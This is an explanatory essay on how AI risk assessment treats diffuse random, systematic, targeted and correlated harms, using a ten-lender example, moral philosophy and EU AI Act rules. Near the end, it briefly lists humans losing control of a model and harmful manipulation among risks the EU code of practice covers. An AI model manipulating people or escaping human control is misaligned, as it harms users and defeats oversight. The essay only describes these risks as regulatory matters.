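# Diffuse random harms and targeted harms in assessing AI risk

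## Ways the same amount of harm can fall on people

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do and deciding how much of it to accept. Companies do this before they release a product, and regulators do it when they decide which products need rules. Both usually start from how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the two (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it in much the same way.

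Expected harm is the probability of a harm times its severity, summed over everyone exposed. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000, the expected harm is $50 per person and $500,000 in total. People have calculated such averages since the seventeenth century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the habit of calling them "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 assessment of nuclear reactors. This is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. The measure is appealing because one number lets an assessor compare a leaking pipe with a misread scan.

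Multiplying also throws information away. Two systems with equal expected harm can differ in whom they harm, in how often they harm the same person, and in whether the harms arrive together. Four patterns need separate names:

- Diffuse random harm could strike anyone exposed, with each case independent of the others.
- Systematic harm falls more often on the same people or groups because of how a system works, whether or not anyone intends it.
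- Targeted harm results from a person or a model selecting particular people and treating them differently.
- Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if the systems were independent.

A single harm can fit several of these categories. Usage also varies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, applies "diffuse harm" to unequal access to AI in rural communities and low-income households, though that harm is systematic by these definitions.

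### Ten lenders

Suppose that 100,000 people, all of whom would repay a loan, each apply to ten lenders, one a day for ten days. The lenders wrongly refuse one application in ten, which makes 100,000 wrongful refusals out of a million applications. If every refusal is equally bad, these figures determine the expected harm, but not how the refusals are distributed among the applicants.

If each lender's errors are independent of the other lenders' errors and of who is applying, the harm is diffuse and random. About 35,000 people receive no wrongful refusals, and another 39,000 receive exactly one. The chance that all ten lenders wrongly refuse a given person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. On average, the exercise would have to run about 100,000 times before that happened to anyone.

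Now suppose a tenth of the applicants face an error rate of 55% and everyone else faces 5%. The average is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10), but the 10,000 people in the high-error group now receive 55,000 of the 100,000 refusals. They average 5.5 refusals each, while everyone else averages 0.5. About 7,400 people receive five or more, compared with about 160 if errors were independent and everyone faced the same rate. An auditor who checks only the average error rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

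In a third case, all ten lenders buy the same algorithm, which makes the same mistake about the same person every time. Then 10,000 people receive ten refusals each and 90,000 receive none. When every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them, it is called systemic rejection, and here it happens to one applicant in ten.

In the last case, the lenders share a system that works perfectly for nine days and refuses everyone on the tenth. All 100,000 refusals happen that day, and each applicant gets exactly one.

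| Version | People with no wrongful refusal | People with five or more | People refused by all ten | Refusals on the worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal rates | about 34,900 | about 160 | practically none | about 10,000 |
| Independent errors, unequal rates | about 53,900 | about 7,400 | about 25 | about 10,000 |
| One shared algorithm | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
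| One day of total failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

An assessor can account for how harms cluster and still calculate expected harm as probability times severity. Ten refusals that leave one person with no credit are arguably worse than ten refusals spread over ten people who each borrow elsewhere, so the assessor should give the first outcome a higher severity score. But this only works if the assessor already knows how the refusals cluster, and an average error rate does not contain that information.

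Human decisions were never fully independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that hiring managers at different firms often want the same things and share the same biases, so they turn away similar people. Some applicants also deserve to fail everywhere, such as a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. To measure the excess, the paper proposes dividing the observed rate of universal failure by the rate that independent failures would produce, and calls the result outcome homogenization. In the lending example, this ratio is 1 for independent errors at equal rates, about 2.5 million for the unequal rates, and a billion for the shared algorithm.

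Those ratios are enormous because the example is simplified. The pattern also occurs in real markets, though less starkly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions screened by one vendor's models were rejected for all ten. Some of those rejections may have been deserved, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 10,000 borrowers.

### Two kinds of correlation

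The shared algorithm and the day of total failure are different, although both come from a shared system and people easily conflate them by calling both "correlated".

With the shared algorithm, the lenders' decisions about each person are correlated, so an applicant refused by the first lender is refused by the other nine too. This doesn't show in the daily totals, which stay at 10,000 refusals. On the day of total failure, outcomes are correlated across people, because every applicant is refused. An auditor who counted each applicant's refusals over the ten days, but ignored their dates, would find the harm equally distributed.

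An outage can concentrate harm as much as a shared algorithm does. Suppose each person sends all ten applications on a single day, and a tenth of the people apply each day. Everyone who applies on the day of the outage then receives ten refusals, so the outage shuts 10,000 people out of credit, as the shared algorithm did.

Engineers have long worried about correlated failures at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But a single fire, or a mistake the maintenance crew repeats on each valve, can make all three fail, so the individual probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

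This kind of correlation also shows why an average can mislead even someone who cares only about totals. Suppose the shared system has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any given day, instead of failing exactly once every ten days. Over many ten-day rounds, the average is still 100,000 wrongful refusals, but about 35% of rounds have none and about 26% have 200,000 or more. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. They used the list to plot a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level, whereas the expected harm gives only the mean.

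The failing system is easy to identify on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The shared algorithm is much harder to distinguish from independent errors, because both produce about 100,000 refusals in every round and their curves of total damage look nearly the same. To tell them apart, an analyst has to ask who bears the damage. Kaplan and Garrick's scheme allows this because damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and property. An analyst can give each group of people its own dimension, but has to choose to do so.

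Systematic harm can make errors correlate across decision-makers even when they share no system. In the version with unequal error rates, the lenders still err independently for any given applicant. But a first refusal makes it more likely that the applicant is in the high-rate tenth, which raises the chance of refusal at the next lender from 10% to 32.5%. Someone who saw only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the lenders use the same vendor.

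How much a shared algorithm adds to exclusion depends on the market. The example assumes that each lender applies a fixed standard and could lend to everybody. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) stress in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that there is a fixed number of jobs to fill. When the number of places is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a place, but not how many people do.

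### Intent

The table does not record intent. The 10,000 borrowers might receive their ten refusals because the algorithm's training data held few people with financial histories like theirs, or because someone put their names on a blacklist and sold it to all ten lenders. The counts would be identical, but the first case is systematic harm that nobody intended and the second is targeted harm.

Whether harm is targeted or random matters for blame and for remedy. The encyclopedia compares a person who throws a brick from a tall building at somebody below with a person who throws one without checking whether anybody is there. Even if we knew the probability of injury in each case, those probabilities would not obviously capture the moral difference. As for remedy, a lender can fix sparse data by collecting more, but more data does nothing against a blacklist and may make it more accurate.

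Whether harm is targeted also doesn't depend on its scale or on whether it is repeated. A fraudster who studies one pensioner and empties their bank account has done targeted harm, even though it creates no disparity between groups. Targeted harms can also easily be correlated. If someone corrupts an entry in a victim's credit file and ten lenders consult it, that one act leads all ten to refuse the victim.

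Systematic and targeted harm are harder to tell apart when a model does the selecting. Every credit model sorts people, and every refusal singles someone out in a weak sense. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici et al., 2025) cites the Dutch welfare case, in which a system wrongly concluded that thousands of families were defrauding the childcare benefit scheme, causing financial losses and unequal treatment. Whether this counts as a system working badly for some households or picking them out depends on how it was designed, which can't be determined from the number of victims.

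### Accidents, misuse and structure

The contrast between random and non-random harm has two sources in the literature on AI, and neither was designed for it.

An older way of sorting AI risks is by cause. In 2019 analysts commonly divided them into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people use a system unethically. A self-driving car misreading the road is an accident, and a deepfake made for fraud is misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels describe only the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their example was Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched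 off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the future of Uber's self-driving unit was in doubt.

People have disputed the boundaries between accidents, misuse and structural risks ever since. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risks as overlapping with the other two. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligence between accidents and misuse, while the researcher Rohin Shah took "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

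The cause of a harm does not determine how it is distributed. An accident can be a one-off collision or a model that fails the same people every week. The shared lending algorithm sounds structural, but it fits badly with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, which is that changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same. If one of the ten lenders switched to an independent algorithm with the same error rate, 9,000 of the 10,000 excluded people would get a loan there, although the total number of wrongful refusals would stay the same.

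Later catalogues kept the emphasis on cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifies them by who or what causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and when it arises. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, so the literature covers deliberate harm as well as accidents. A second classification, by type of harm, includes unequal performance across groups and targeted manipulation. Failures that cascade between interacting AI systems fall under multi-agent risks, which only 7% of the frameworks mention.

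The other source is work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a field planted with one crop can fail all at once. The opposite is polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms. Much of the research concerns applicants whom every firm rejects, rather than failures that strike everyone at once. In simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the share of applicants whom no firm interviews is highest when all firms use one model. When firms choose at random, that share shrinks towards zero as firms are added.

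### The charge against regulators

These strands have led to a complaint about how governments handle AI, which Kaminski (2023) develops most fully in legal terms in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She argues that risk regulation looks at populations and systems rather than individual people, and so overlooks the differences between them. Analysts have often set acceptable risk by reference to an average adult, in practice usually a white man, which neglects people who differ from that benchmark. A large enough collective benefit can obscure even an immense harm to one person. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) raises a different objection, that risk-based rules treat risks as attributes of single systems and their impacts as relatively localised.

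Kaminski's complaint applies to the borrower with ten refusals, whom an average conceals, while the objection to localised thinking applies more to failures that spread between institutions. A regulator could address one complaint without addressing the other. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes deciding which systems to regulate partly by the distribution of harm, considered separately from severity and scale. That would help the borrower, but measuring which groups bear the burden does not by itself show that everything failed on the same day.

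The charge is that regulators, in what they count, test and enforce, attend to harm that could strike anyone at random and neglect harm that keeps returning to the same people, harm that someone aims, and harm that hits many institutions at once. There are also reasons to doubt this. The NIST chapter that defines risk by probability and magnitude also warns that harms may affect groups differently. *Between Niti and Nyaya* found that the governance documents it examined were most explicit about harms directed at children, which are targeted harms. A law can define risk as probability combined with severity in its opening articles and still forbid discrimination or manipulation in later ones, so the definition alone does not prove the charge.

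## Whether it matters who is harmed when the total is the same

Regulators who overlook how a harm is distributed make a mistake only if the distribution matters. Utilitarians have long had a reason to deny that it does. They want the total loss of wellbeing to be as small as possible, so they consider two policies with the same expected harm equally good, whoever the victims are.

The best defence of the view that only the total matters is that the alternatives accept more injuries in order to change who suffers them. Suppose an assessor would rather see 100 injuries scattered at random than 100 injuries within one small group. Unless this preference only breaks ties, the assessor must also prefer some slightly larger number of scattered injuries, perhaps 101, to the 100 concentrated ones, even though one more person would be injured.

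The economist John Harsanyi gave the view a formal basis in 1955. He assumed that each individual, and a planner who chooses for all of them, maximises expected utility: they rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. He also assumed that the planner prefers any option that everybody prefers. It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

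W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The sum in Harsanyi's theorem has no term for how utilities are spread across people, so a planner who wants one has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how a powerful AI should combine people's preferences, stresses that a planner who keeps expected utility but refuses to add up people's utilities can end up making a choice that is bad for everyone.

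Harsanyi's aggregation theorem settles less than it seems to, because it does not fix how much weight each person's utility gets. "Utility" in the proof also represents people's preferences among gambles, which may not measure how much they stand to lose. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, thinks the theorem is significant but its ethical message is hard to summarise.

### Fair chances

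In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that a social planner should maximise expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients, Ada and Ben, who need it equally. If giving it to either is worth 1, then tossing a fair coin is also worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and so is tossing a coin loaded 99 to 1 in Ada's favour. Diamond thought that valuing these options equally clashed with what people feel about justice, as Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly*. The fair coin seems better than handing Ada the drug, because it gives Ben a chance.

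In "Fairness" (1991), the philosopher John Broome tried to explain what the coin adds. He defined a person's claim to a good as a reason to give it to them that is also a duty owed to them. We ought to satisfy claims, but fairness, in Broome's view, only requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength, so whether Ben is treated fairly depends on what Ada gets. With one dose and two equal claims, giving the drug to neither would be perfectly fair, but the benefit of using it outweighs the loss of fairness. Tossing a coin is fairer than picking Ada, because it gives them equal chances, but less fair than throwing the drug away, because only one of them gets the drug.

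The coin gives each patient a 50% chance of getting the drug. Piller argues that commentators have wrongly read Broome as treating this chance as half the drug, and that such a "probabilistic division" divides the good in name only. Cutting a loaf in half divides all of it, but after each patient has been given a 50% chance, the whole dose will still go to one of them and none to the other.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply by describing the outcomes more finely. "Ada gets the drug after a fair toss" and "Ada gets the drug because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes, and perhaps Ben is worse off in the second because the doctor treated him unfairly. The planner can then prefer the coin and still maximise expected utility. This also explains why the planner shouldn't toss again once the coin has landed in Ada's favour, since Ben has already had his chance. But the reply concedes that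 the size of a loss depends on how somebody chose the loser, and an assessor who multiplies the number of refusals by their average harm would not record that.

Unequal claims are harder for Broome to handle. He recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better chances. Brad Hooker imagined one person who needs a medicine to save their life and another who needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, should the second person get a one-in-a-thousand chance? Piller objects that this example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit, and offers one that avoids this. Two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did far more of the work, a lottery that sent the other home would seem unfair, but if one did only slightly more, a lottery seems reasonable. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood add that the right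 weights are almost impossible to calculate. Hedden and Raghavan defend shared hiring algorithms partly on the grounds that claims to a job differ with merit.

Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

The argument from fair chances fits systematic harm best. In the lending example, every applicant would have repaid, so their claims to a loan were arguably equal, yet a tenth of them faced an error rate eleven times everyone else's. The argument explains less about targeted harm, because a fraudster who drew victims' names from a hat would give everyone an equal chance and still wrong the people he robbed. Under Broome's standard, the day when the lenders' shared system refuses everybody is perfectly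 fair, because equal claims are treated equally.

### Equal risks and mass casualties

People who care about the pattern of harm can disagree about which pattern is bad. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) formalizes two attitudes towards policies that might kill people. Risk equity is a preference for making individuals' chances of dying more equal. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for a larger chance of few deaths over a smaller chance of many, when expected deaths are equal.

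In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with the example of Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. One option is certain to kill Ann and spare Bob. The other exposes each of them to an independent 50% risk of death.

| Option | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bears all the risk | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
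| Equal, independent risks | 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% |

An assessor who looks only at expected deaths has no preference. Someone who wants equal risks prefers the bottom row, and someone who fears losing both doctors prefers the top one.

Evening out independent risks always makes the number of deaths more variable if the expected number stays fixed. When person i dies with probability pᵢ, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), or Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ². The first sum is the expected number of deaths, which doesn't change. The second is smallest when everyone's risk is the same, so evening out the risks lowers it and raises the variance. For Ann and Bob, the variance rises from 0 to 0.5.

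People who rely on the same software are unlikely to face independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict between equalising risks and avoiding catastrophe can disappear or get worse when risks are linked. In their example, one person faces a risk of 1/2 and another an independent risk of 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then equalises the risks at 3/8 each. If the two people never die together, the policy is both more equal and less catastrophic. If they always die together, the chance that both die triples to 3/8. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a better car navigation system could narrow the gap between good and bad drivers, but a software bug might crash the system in every car on the same date.

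Risk equity has an obvious drawback in the doctors' case. Moving from the top row to the bottom one doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths, and it gives Bob, who was in no danger, an even chance of dying. Ann can fairly answer that she did nothing to deserve bearing the whole risk, but Bob is also entitled to a reason for being put in danger.

A sharper objection to catastrophe aversion comes from another choice that Stefánsson describes. Under one option, a coin toss decides which of two doctors dies, and under the other it decides whether both die or neither does. Each doctor's risk of death is 50% either way, but a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the option that kills exactly one. If this preference is more than a tie-breaker, the planner should keep it even when the chance of both dying is slightly lower, say 49%. The planner would then be rejecting the option that is safer for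 both doctors.

The planner might reply that the other villagers count too, and that they would have no doctor at all. This is a good reply, but a defender of expected harm can accept it by adding the villagers' losses to the total. Much of the fear of simultaneous failures comes from similar losses, which occur because nobody is left to treat the injured or take over the work. The remaining dispute is whether a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred scattered deaths when the deaths cause no further harm.

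Surveys do not settle the matter. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them, and reported that most respondents showed catastrophe aversion rather than a preference for equity. This was a weak test of whether people want equal risks, because the unidentified victim could be any of the N people. Later research has found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

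Risk equity gives a regulator reason to worry about systematic harm, and catastrophe aversion about failures that harm many people at once. A regulator who adopts both will sometimes have to trade one off against the other. Keeney defined both attitudes in terms of deaths, so neither covers repeated harm to one person.

### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualists reject adding up harms across people. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. To test a policy, a contractualist compares individual complaints one at a time, so a million people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

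When a policy imposes risks, it is unclear what people may object to. On the ex ante view, they may object to their prospects before the outcome is known. On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally took, they may object to the outcomes the policy will foreseeably produce, even if nobody yet knows who will suffer them.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Only one type of vaccine can be produced.

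| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but with a permanent limp | 0 |
| 2 | Each has an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death and is otherwise unharmed | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 identified children die because of their genes and the rest are unharmed | 1,000 |

Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected harm, but they are very different on the ex ante view. Parents thinking only of their own child could well prefer a tiny risk of death to a certain limp, so each child could accept Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. The 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help would reject it. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than both, because Vaccines 2 and 3 each leave about 1,000 children dead, and a death justifies a stronger complaint than a limp does. Contractualism supports a moral distinction between random and systematic harm here only if its defenders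 judge policies by people's prospects.

Frick defends the ex ante view. Its supporters point out that almost any useful activity, done on a large enough scale, will kill someone, so the ex post view could forbid far too much. *The Luckless and the Doomed* takes this problem seriously but argues that ex post contractualism should not be ruled out. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, however, the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of a risky but useful practice are owed compensation. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches many, but perhaps not all, of our intuitions about cases where saving the greatest number conflicts with saving those most at risk.

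Perhaps the strongest objection is that prospects depend on what people know. Suppose nobody has tested for the gene that makes Vaccine 3 fail. Then, on the available evidence, every child faces the same 1-in-1,000 risk as with Vaccine 2, and no child has a special complaint, even though the same 1,000 children will die. An AI developer could likewise make a product easier to justify by not checking whom it harms. Ex ante contractualists can answer that developers must use evidence they could easily have collected. But they then need to say how much checking is enough, because with enough detail even Vaccine 2's victims might have been identifiable in advance.

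Judging by prospects accounts well for systematic harm that someone can predict and for targeted harm, where the perpetrator has already picked the victim. But it doesn't account for whether failures happen simultaneously. If Vaccine 2 had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing for all million children at once, each child's prospects would be the same as before.

### Repeated harm

The arguments so far need only one harm per person. Another applies when the same person is harmed repeatedly, because each further harm can be worse than the last. A first loan refusal may waste an afternoon, while a tenth may leave someone without a house. Suppose a person's first refusal lowers their wellbeing by 1 unit, the second by 2, and so on. Ten refusals for one person then lower total wellbeing by 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, but one refusal each for ten people lowers it by only 10.

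Utilitarians can accept this argument, since an assessor can score clustered refusals as more severe and still calculate expected harm. The same reasoning can also make clustered harms less severe. Someone whose home address has already leaked online may lose little from a second leak of the same address. Harms like this do more damage when the incidents are spread over more people.

Prioritarians hold that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already worse off, even if it reduces that person's wellbeing by no more than it would reduce anyone else's. *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares utilitarian and prioritarian ways of valuing reductions in the risk of death, applied either to people's prospects or to their outcomes.

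Suppose two people each have 100 units of wellbeing, and ten harms each reduce one person's wellbeing by 5. If the harms are shared equally, both people end up with 75. If they all fall on one person, that person ends up with 50 and the other stays at 100. Both totals are 150, so simple addition ranks the outcomes equally. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of wellbeing instead gets about 17.3 for the equal split and 17.1 for the unequal one, and so prefers to share the harms.

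This prioritarian would accept up to about 54 units of evenly shared loss to avoid putting a loss of 50 on one person. Utilitarians object to the 4 or so extra units of harm, but sharing the loss would leave that person with about 73 units instead of 50. Whether that justifies the extra harm depends on how much priority the worse off deserve, and the square root is only one way to set that priority.

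Accumulation matters whenever harm repeatedly falls on the same person, whether because a model misclassifies them, every lender uses the same model, or a stalker keeps pursuing them. It gives no special reason to worry about a one-time fraud, or about an outage that leads to a single refusal for each person.

### Discrimination and arbitrary exclusion

A lender who refuses a qualified applicant because of race wrongs that applicant, even if a random mistake would have harmed them just as much. The objection is to the lender's reason, so it doesn't depend on how many refusals there are or how they cluster. Utilitarians can try to explain the difference by counting humiliation and the way discrimination entrenches social hierarchies. This explains a great deal, but it works less well for an applicant who never learns why the lender refused and whose case has no wider effects. Many people would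 say that the lender wronged that applicant too.

Many algorithmic mistakes involve no such reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman ask whether it is wrong for a lender to refuse someone on arbitrary grounds, such as the colour of their shoelaces. They argue that the complaint makes most sense if "arbitrary" means that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly, since an algorithm follows rules and so can't be arbitrary in the sense of having none. But the applicant is then complaining that the lender is bad at making money, and the lender has no duty to the applicant to be good at it. A single arbitrary refusal is therefore not wrong in itself, unless the lender has broken a promise or violated some other right. Racial discrimination, by contrast, can be wrong even when it serves the lender's aims.

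Their answer changes when many institutions use the same rule. If the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data all happened to default on their loans, the model might learn to refuse every Williams graduate. Those graduates can borrow elsewhere if only one bank uses the model, but if every bank does, they can't borrow at all. Creel and Hellman hold that excluding people from such an important part of life needs a justification. They object to the systematic exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because an arbitrary rule provides no justification for it. A rule that does help lenders provides some, though perhaps not enough.

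This argument also applies to people whom discrimination law may not protect. A model can have equal error rates across races and sexes and still misjudge the same person at every employer that uses it. Creel and Hellman's remedy, like Diamond's coin, relies on chance. Suppose ten applicants are qualified, and two equally good models each wrongly reject one of them, the first Juan and the second Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan is always rejected. If employers instead choose between the models at random for each decision, Juan and Alice will both sometimes be accepted, with little or no loss of accuracy.

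The best reply is that none of this requires giving up expected harm as a measure. Creel and Hellman point to several moral theories that would condemn broad exclusion, but say they do not themselves argue that it is wrong. A utilitarian can agree that it is wrong by counting the loss of all credit as a very severe harm. Lending suits Creel and Hellman's argument better than hiring for a fixed number of jobs, because lending to one person need not mean refusing another.

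## Which harms AI laws and safety rules count

The charge against regulators is about which harms they count, so it can be tested by reading their rules. What matters in each rule is what qualifies as one harm, how large that harm must be, and whether it matters who suffers it.

### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a company usually doesn't have to estimate either to find out which rules apply to it, because legislators sorted the uses of AI in advance. They banned a few and attached heavier duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses. They also wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products.

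Two of the bans in Article 5 deal with targeted harm. One covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The other covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, but one victim is enough. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect.

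The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover an ordinary image generator if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence and abuse, against women in particular. Legislators plainly considered who suffers the harm, and they set no minimum number of victims.

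The bans on manipulation still leave gaps. If somebody sells a blacklist to ten lenders, the people on it lose their loans even though nobody has distorted their behaviour.

The EU's AI Act addresses systematic harm mainly through its high-risk list, which includes AI that screens job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or assesses their eligibility for public benefits. Article 7 sets out what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the list. One criterion is whether the harm could disproportionately affect a particular group, which legislators would have had no reason to include if they cared only about total harm. Others include whether people can realistically opt out and whether a bad outcome is easy to reverse.

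Once a use is on the list, the provider must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. Some organisations that use the system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this second duty covers public authorities but only a minority of private firms. Both duties also apply to one system at a time, so an auditor could approve ten lenders' systems separately without learning that they all refuse the same people.

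Companies often need data on race, health or religion to check for bias, but EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The 2026 regulation widened an exception for this purpose, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Under strict safeguards, it is now also open to organisations that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI. The exception explicitly creates no obligation for these added groups to look for bias.

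The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, including those with only one victim. Under Article 3, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, so a hiring tool that illegally discriminates can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anybody.

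Failures that hit many institutions at once are harder to fit into this definition. The relevant clause covers only serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an outage that stops every lender for a day would not qualify. A separate definition, of "widespread infringement", comes closer to covering correlated harm. One version of it covers an operator that commits the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time, and companies must report such cases within two days, compared with 15 for most serious incidents. But the practice has to be unlawful, and a model that makes the same error about the same person everywhere may not break any law.

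### What applies now

Most of the Act's protections against systematic harm have not taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

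Systems already on the market by the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, and in the meantime the provider may keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. A vendor could release a hiring model in 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never have to check it for bias under the Act. Employment law would still prohibit the vendor's customers from discriminating.

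The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers must make models released before the rules applied comply by August 2027.

The EU's rules on the most dangerous models took effect more than two years before its rules on hiring and credit are due to. This order partly supports the charge against regulators, although the stated reason for delaying the hiring and credit rules is administrative. The new bans on abusive images are evidence against the charge, because they took effect little more than four months after publication.

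### Systemic risk in two EU laws

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models. This differs from the term's meaning in finance, where systemic risk is the danger that linked failures disable a whole system.

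This last condition could describe algorithmic monoculture, since a flaw in one model can spread to thousands of products. But the definition is much narrower because it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced AI. Ten banks that share a simple credit-scoring algorithm create a correlated risk that doesn't meet this requirement.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses "systemic risk" more broadly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and children's rights. They must also assess risks to elections, civic debate and public security, and a final group of risks, including those related to gender-based violence, public health and mental well-being. Several of these categories specify who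 is harmed, and none depends on how advanced the platform's technology is.

Platforms must consider how severe and how probable these risks are, so an assessor can weigh both and still ask who bears the harm. But a long list of risks doesn't guarantee a thorough assessment. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites an early analysis of the platforms' reports, which found that platforms focused on what users did and gave less attention to the design of their own algorithms.

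### How the EU's code of practice treats discrimination

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, which the Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the procedure for safety. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

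CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code while Meta refused to sign. It also said signing would earn providers a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The preamble to the 2026 regulation contradicts this, although providers may use the code to help show they comply.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

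- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Most of this list concerns people or models acting deliberately, which suggests that regulators don't think only about accidents. But deliberate harm is not always targeted. Someone who releases an engineered virus may not care whom it kills, in which case the harm is close to random from the victims' point of view.

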